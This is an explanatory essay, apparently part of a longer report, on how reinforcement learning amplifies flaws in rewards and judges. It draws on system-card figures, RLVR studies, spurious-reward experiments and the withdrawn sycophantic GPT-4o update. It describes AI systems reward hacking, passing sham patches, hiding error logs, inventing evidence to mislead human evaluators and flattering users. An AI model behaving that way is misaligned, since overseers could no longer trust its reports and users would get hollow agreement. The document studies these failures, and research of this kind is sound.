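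Experiments on reward hacking, or earning high reward in a way that the designers did not intend and would not endorse, broadly fit this picture. The AI company Prime Intellect trained models on instruction-following tasks that also carried a hidden reward for certain keywords. The frequency of a rewarded pattern before training could predict when a model would take it up. But no level of rarity was safe, because training amplified even patterns with a starting frequency near zero, though more slowly.

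The starting model matters in other ways too. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that these models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next, whereas GPT-OSS models did so more readily in fine-tuning experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable automatic checks, reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A model may be too weak to find an exploit that a stronger model might find.

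Developers would like to measure $q$ before training begins. EleutherAI explains that this is hard because many different texts can carry out the same exploit, so an estimate can miss the most likely ones and come out far too low. There may also be other exploits that nobody thought to look for. The group hopes that the trend in rough estimates will still predict when hacking emerges.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the company had tested some computer-use training environments with older, weaker models, which missed shortcuts that the new model then found during training. The weaker models found more of these shortcuts when given much more computation per task, along with better prompts and tools. More search can partly make up for less ability, just as a larger $N$ makes up for a smaller $q$.

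### How often shortcuts earn reward in frontier training

The same card, dated 1 September 2026, reports how often cheating earned reward. Another Claude model screened episodes from every step of training for attempts to get answers from outside the task's materials, and judged whether each attempt had earned reward. On a large family of agentic coding environments, where the model works through a programming task over many steps, the rate of rewarded cheating was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Earlier models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, had rates between 0.12% and 0.44%. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the environments that the recent models shared. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of attempts.

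In April 2026, Anthropic published figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One unintended shortcut appeared in about 0.05% of all training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, and an automated review flagged a broader class of such behaviour in about 0.2%.

These rates are high enough for reinforcement to act on. At a rate of 0.06%, a batch of 1,000 episodes would contain at least one rewarded case about 45% of the time. If such cases were like the sham patches in the example, they would take over after just over 200 updates. But Anthropic found that the rates for Mythos 5.1 stayed roughly stable throughout training.

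One likely reason is that most attempts went unrewarded. If 20% of episodes contained an attempt and 0.06% contained a rewarded one, about one attempt in 330 was rewarded, while a sham patch in the example passes 95% of the time. The ratio is approximate because the two figures cover overlapping but not identical environments. A model that tries a shortcut and fails may also still earn the reward through honest work. Despite the low average, cheating may nearly always succeed in some individual environments. The count also omits any cheating that the model acting as judge failed to detect.

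### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If reinforcement works only on what a model already does, the model may be unable to learn anything new from it. Researchers have debated this mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier, such as an answer key or a test suite, assigns the reward automatically.

The dispute centres on a measure called pass@k. The model attempts each problem $k$ times, and a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. On a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the expected score is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for large $k$ measures how many problems it can solve at all when given many attempts.

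Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might solve each of the two problems on a test in 10% of attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

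A model can reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The starting model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to pass a good set of program tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, and concluded that RLVR makes existing reasoning more reliable without adding fundamentally new reasoning. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve, as one would expect, because the stronger model supplies decisions that the weaker one would not have tried.

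Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains grew with longer training and tended to be largest where the starting model was weak. The starting model had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, but that does not explain the gains from the later reinforcement.

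More recent work suggests that training teaches a model to solve some problems while it loses the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through standard RLVR. Some that the model had initially failed on all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training went on, more and more formerly solvable problems stopped being so, and the total could fall despite the gains. The study also grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and restricted updates to one group at a time. Updates on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's level, while updates on problems with more successes could lower it. A model that fails a problem eight times may still have a success rate of a few per cent, so later attempts can still produce a success to reinforce.

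*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a training method that helps a model stay able to solve problems it solved only occasionally before training, and finds that most of the method's advantage comes from preserving this ability. The evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting abilities, whereas ordinary RLVR gets no training signal from problems with no correct attempt.

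In support of the sharpening view, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. This finding is too narrow to extend confidently to programming or long tasks.

Part of the disagreement comes from how ability is measured. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so pass@256 often can't distinguish a new ability from a very rare one, though the difference matters little to someone who needs the problem solved. There is strong evidence that ordinary RLVR runs mostly make existing solutions more reliable, but the claim that reinforcement can never do more than that looks wrong. The losses deserve as much attention as the gains, because the reward can't restore a good decision once training has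 made it too rare to sample.

### Gains from random rewards

A model's scores can rise after training even when the feedback was unsound, as Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with rewards assigned at random. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format of the answer.

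Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Once a probability has left that range, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but allows updates that would bring it back. In a plain policy gradient, which has no clipping, the updates from random rewards cancel on average because the rewards favour no attempt over any other.

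Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1, but if it falls below 0.72, the remaining pushes raise it again. A token with a probability of 0.01 can cross either limit and be pushed back. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing out computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. In these models, the habit is correlated with correct answers. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models, which had no such useful habit to amplify.

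Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review also cites findings that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices, and treats its own training data as free of overlap with Qwen's.

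The gains may also be smaller than reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took the pre-training accuracies reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared them with official or standardised results. If a paper understates how accurate the model was before reinforcement learning, part of the reported improvement may only reflect the model learning to handle the test's prompt and answer format.

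*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test the starting model. In one experiment, it trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The final accuracies differed sharply, although the rewards were unrelated to correctness in both cases. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper, the prompt elicits behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

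Whatever the mechanism, a rising score is weak evidence that the feedback was good. A developer who had loaded the wrong answer key for Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have seen a large improvement and might have thought the training was working. A second run with random rewards would have exposed the problem, since correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points in that experiment. Testing on new problems and other model families helps for the same reason. But beating random rewards shows only that a reward carries some information about the outcomes. The test suite in the repair example would easily beat random rewards, even though it favours sham patches.

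## Errors in judging outcomes: which average out and which are learned

Trying a good decision helps only if the judge recognises it as good. Some judging errors cancel out over many trials and do little harm beyond slowing learning, while others teach the system an unwanted habit. A developer can't tell which to expect from the error rate alone. It matters more whether the errors depend on what the system does, and whether the judge can see the consequences the designers care about.

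### Where the judged outcome is nearly the goal

The rules of Go determine who has won, and winning is all the designers want. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Mathematics problems with a known numerical answer come close to this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO on 16 attempts per question without the usual first stage of imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek scored the attempts by rule, comparing final answers with an answer key and running programs against test cases. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek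 R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), published a month later, gives the final figure as 71.0%, which is still more than four times the starting accuracy.

R1-Zero also learned to write longer solutions and to check its own work, though DeepSeek had rewarded neither directly. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because the reward didn't depend on readability. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

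DeepSeek used fixed rules to score reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit learned reward models, which predict the score a person would give. It needed reward models for general conversation, which has no answer key, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, each with three tests. When the tests ran without added errors, the model's average score on 90 other problems rose from 0.487 to 0.884.

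Even tests and proof checkers can miss errors. According to *Checking the Checkers*, MBPP's original tests accept 15.3% of the starting models' programs that a larger set of tests rejects, although only about half of such programs turn out to be wrong on inspection. Proof checkers such as Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. The faults included statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove.

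### Errors that don't depend on the decision

Suppose option A succeeds 80% of the time and option B 60%, as in the earlier examples, and the judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time whatever the option or outcome. A passes in $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of trials and B in 56%. A still passes more often, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The number of trials needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many. Slightly greater variation in the verdicts raises this to about 3.2 times.

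| Wrong verdicts | A passes | B passes | Trials needed, relative to no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 68% | 56% | 3.2 |
| 30% | 62% | 54% | 7.6 |
| 40% | 56% | 52% | 31 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 60% | 44% | 48% | B appears better |

Real judges seldom err equally in both directions. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, therefore use two rates: $\rho_0$, the chance that a wrong answer passes, and $\rho_1$, the chance that a right one fails. An option with true success rate $s$ then passes at the rate

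$$\rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,s.$$

The better option stays ahead as long as $J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ is positive. For example, a judge that fails 60% of right answers but passes only 5% of wrong ones has $J = 0.35$, so it still ranks the options correctly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO in which wrong solutions die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. When $J$ is positive, noise mainly affects how long the wrong solutions take to die out.

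In practice, random errors can also lower the final result, because training may stop before the slower learner has caught up. Another cause is the penalty that many developers add for moving away from the starting model. Under the standard penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ if the judge is perfect, but only by $e^{J/\beta}$ if the judge makes random errors. If the model starts at 10% accuracy and $\beta$ is 0.2, it should reach 94% with a perfect judge but only 69% when $J = 0.6$, however long it trains. With a weight as small as the 0.001 that DeepSeek used, this effect is negligible.

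The effect of errors also depends on how they cluster. When Plesner and colleagues deliberately reversed every test result in 20% of the groups of attempts used in training, the average score late in training stayed within a point of the 0.890 achieved without errors. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss remains possible. At 30% the observed loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. Reversing all of a group's results reverses every advantage in it, so the average update keeps its direction as long as fewer than half of the groups are reversed.

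Errors on individual attempts did more damage than errors on whole groups. At a 10% error rate, individual errors lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while group errors lowered it to 0.891, though only two runs had individual errors. One likely reason is that individual errors can cause an update when all eight attempts at a problem are wrong. If each attempt has its own 10% chance of passing by mistake, there is a 57% chance that at least one does, and a lone false pass gets an advantage of 2.65. If the whole group's verdicts flip instead, all eight pass and the update is zero. The updates caused by individual errors favour no particular mistake, but they make learning less steady.

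Models also differ in how well they tolerate reversed rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

A wrong entry in an answer key is more dangerous than a random slip, because every attempt at that problem is graded against it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that training on wrong labels gives clearly worse results than training on correct ones, even with algorithms designed to cope with noise. One of these was a correction by Cai and colleagues, who had reported that it performed nearly as well as training without noise in their own experiments. Their derivation assumes that the judge's chance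 of error depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, not on what it says. The wrong labels in the 2026 study were a model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes that a model was already likely to make.

### Errors that favour one kind of decision

Now suppose the judge's only error is to pass a fraction $f$ of B's failures. B's pass rate is then $0.6 + 0.4f$, which is higher than A's 80% when $f$ is above one half. At $f = 0.6$, B passes 84% of the time, and training moves toward the worse option. If the system uses each option half the time, this judge is wrong in only 12% of cases. A judge that erred at random in 40% of cases would still rank the options correctly.

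As in the repair example, the judge's error rate depends on the policy. It is 0.24% when the system uses B for 1% of its decisions and 24% when it uses B for all of them. As the system moves from the first policy to the second, the measured success rate rises from 80% to 84%, while the true success rate falls from 80% to 60%.

Wrongful rejections can also put A below B, if the judge rejects more than a quarter of A's successes and makes no other mistake. But they often do less harm, because the system may find another way to present a good answer so that the judge accepts it. That isn't possible when the judge rejects the intended decision in every form, as the test suite in the repair example rejects honest reports.

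*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested these patterns on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers can be computed exactly. The models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct judge. The researchers then built specific faults into the judge and trained each model for 500 steps.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the judge rejected every answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model filled its answers with repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

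Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the judge passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and true accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Once nearly all attempts contain the word, nearly all attempts pass, and GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write Python-like code that was never run and then make up its output.

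Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that outputs containing a pattern would receive from a perfect judge:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs with pattern $t$. Among patterns that were common at the start, those with a positive value tended to end in a plateau and those with a negative value in collapse. Rare patterns with a negative value mostly faded. That is reassuring only up to a point, since a rare shortcut can take far more than 500 updates to overtake honest work.

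A judge that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. When the judge accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the model toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

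Replacing the faulty judge with a perfect one at every tenth step rescued most of the runs that had levelled off. In the collapsing case, this only slowed the collapse, but replacing the judge at every second step prevented it. Usually the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

The faults in these experiments were artificial, but models have found similar ones in working judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run with a judge that favoured phrases typical of the start of an argument, 94% of the outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But in one study, leaky program tests inflated the training reward and barely affected accuracy on new problems.

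$J$ doesn't show whether a model can learn to exploit a checker's errors. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.90. A language model used as a judge failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.50. If the judge's errors were random, they would only slow training, but if a particular phrase triggers the false passes, the model being trained can learn to use that phrase instead of solving the problems.

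Developers could ask several judges and take a majority vote. If nine judges each err independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges share, and *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that nine leading language models make such similar mistakes that they count for about two independent votes.

A judge's error rate also depends on the system being tested. One judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Stronger optimisation makes such errors worse because it is more likely to find outputs that exploit them. Some systems can also alter the judge itself.

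### Bad luck and bad judgement

A good decision can earn a low reward even when the judge makes no mistake. For example, an agent may attempt a genuine repair on a hard bug and fail, and the tests correctly reject it. Genuine repairs in the earlier example earn 0.60 on average, so further trials correct the impression left by one failure. A sham patch is a bad decision, and the tests are wrong to pass it. Because most later sham patches will pass too, further trials only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

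Developers can tell these cases apart by repeating the decision or re-examining its outcome. The genuine repair may well succeed on another attempt, although a closer look at the failed attempt will confirm that it failed. The sham patch will probably pass again if repeated, but a closer look will reveal the fault.

Luck can also make a bad decision look good to an accurate judge. Suppose an option gains 1 in 999 out of 1,000 cases and loses 2,000 in the other. It loses about 1 on average, but a learner that tries it 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the loss. Better judging doesn't help, because there is nothing to detect until the loss occurs.

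### Consequences the judge doesn't see

A judge can accurately score everything it measures without measuring what the designer wants. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% higher on average than human players.

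The game counted every target correctly, so more data would not have fixed the problem. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which encourages progress towards a goal. Shaping is safe if it depends only on the change in some measure of progress, such as distance along the course. The boat would then lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so a full circle would earn nothing. The game instead gave points for targets without deducting any on the way back, so the boat could earn points by circling.

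Anyone who watched the burning boat could see that something was wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case in which the judge doesn't see everything that happened. It considers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outcomes and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. If people see everything and tend to prefer better outcomes in a regular way, enough comparisons reveal which policy is best. If they see only part of what happened, they have to guess the rest, and their choices reveal how good each outcome looks to them.

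Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $V_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its apparent value. The gap between them is the average amount by which people overestimate outcomes, $E^+$, minus the average amount by which they underestimate them, $E^-$:

$$V_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - V(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose training finds a policy with the highest apparent value, but the policy with the highest true value has a lower apparent value. The learned policy then looks better than the best policy but is truly worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy seeks overestimation, and overjustification when a policy gives up true value to reduce underestimation. Neither requires the system to intend to deceive.

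In one example, an agent installs software and can hide any error messages. The values in the table are made up. An installation works half the time, and a working one is worth 1. A failure is worth −0.5 if people see it and −1 if they don't, and skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log contains no message, people think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation, so they value such a log at −0.1.

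| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 0.45 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.10 |

Hiding errors looks best whenever people think that fewer than half of the silent logs conceal a failure. Once the agent always hides errors, every silent log comes from a failed installation. If people knew this, they would value the silent log at −1, and hiding errors would no longer look best. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if people know the agent's exact policy and reason perfectly about it, but evaluators seldom know how a system's behaviour has changed during training.

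Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce long, unwanted logs just to prove that it did the work. A system can even learn to hide bad luck, or to give something up to reveal good luck.

A training method that accounts for what people can't see helps in some cases. In four small tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method given the evaluators' beliefs found it in three, once by luck. Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to specify. When two different outcomes always look the same to evaluators, no number of comparisons can show how they would value each one.

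The theorem concerns policies that are optimal for the evaluators' feedback, and it assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It doesn't show how often ordinary training reaches such a policy.

### When people are the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with human evaluators. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks whose right answers they already knew. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward came from either a model trained on judgements of such arguments or one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually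 check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They could run the programs on their own tests, and they earned more money for correct judgements. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

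| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin flip. On the programming task, they spent slightly more time on each program after the models' training and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

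The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled programs that were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When rewarded for true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused these problems, not reinforcement itself.

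The experiment used small, old models and gave evaluators only minutes, so its exact figures are weak evidence about today's systems or about experts with better tools. Later work found a similar weakness in automatic judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained with GRPO against a judge of individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the apparent improvement came from wording.

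### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so these ratings can reward agreement even when it is undeserved.

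OpenAI believed that the ratings and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial. This was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separated the causes.

The ratings also left out later consequences, because users rate an answer soon after reading it, before anyone knows whether the advice was good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

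OpenAI's checks before the release had largely missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also went well, but such trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could share the reward's bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it.

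The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good.

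## What stronger optimisation does to a flawed reward

Training on a flawed reward can improve a system for a while and then make it worse, even if the reward stays the same. Early in training, most of the available gain in reward comes from dropping bad decisions that the judge also scores as bad. Once those are gone, exploiting the judge's mistakes may bring the largest remaining gain.

### The repair agent under a KL penalty

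The penalty that many developers add for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$ usually measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when the trained policy relies on decisions that the starting policy hardly ever made. Training then aims for the highest value of the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. The weight $\beta$ is the price of moving away. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give the best policy under this objective as

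$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

Each option's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the repair agent starts with 60% genuine repairs, 39% honest reports and 1% sham patches. As before, their expected rewards are 0.60, 0 and 0.95, and their true values are 0.60, 0.10 and −0.95. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{6} \approx 403$ for a repair, 1 for a report and $e^{9.5} \approx 13{,}360$ for a sham patch. Multiplying the starting shares by these numbers gives weights of 242, 0.39 and 134. After rescaling, repairs make up 64% of the decisions and sham patches 36%.

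| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Repairs | Reports | Sham patches | Expected reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 72.4% | 25.8% | 1.7% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 88.6% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 64.4% | 0.1% | 35.5% | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 5.2% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.93 | −0.87 |

The expected reward rises in every row. True value peaks at about 0.49 near $\beta = 0.33$, when sham patches make up about 4% of decisions, and then falls. The policies at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ have almost the same true value, but weakening the penalty slightly would raise it at $\beta = 1$ and lower it at $\beta = 0.2$. With the weight of 0.001 that DeepSeek used, the optimal policy here would choose sham patches almost every time.

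Training without a penalty passes through the same policies. The natural policy gradient in the earlier example multiplies each option's probability by $e^{0.1R}$ at every update and then rescales, so after $t$ updates the policy is the optimum for $\beta = 10/t$. The last four rows therefore also describe the agent after 10, 50, 100 and 200 updates. The best time to stop is around update 30, but the reward keeps rising smoothly after that.

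The turning point depends on how reward and true value vary together. As the penalty weakens, true value changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}(R, V),$$

which is the covariance of reward and true value over the decisions that the current policy makes. At the start, their correlation is 0.76, mainly because repairs beat reports on both measures. By $\beta = 0.1$, reports have almost disappeared. The agent is now choosing between repairs and sham patches, which the tests rank the wrong way round, and the correlation is −0.99.

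### OpenAI's over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this kind of rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't afford to collect human judgements at every stage of training, so they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

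They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

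The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and loses its whole gain by twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses its gain by about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, where it still held. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked or the gap between the proxy and gold scores. This is reassuring about somewhat larger models of the same kind, but the models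 tested only wrote answers to prompts and had no tools for searching for exploits.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not improve the gold score at that distance. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early, as in the repair example. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected gold score rises by a fixed fraction of each increase in the proxy:

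$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the true reward and the error in the measured reward have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. Developers would get less improvement than they expected, but more optimisation would never make the results worse. The gold score can fall only if the errors follow some other pattern.

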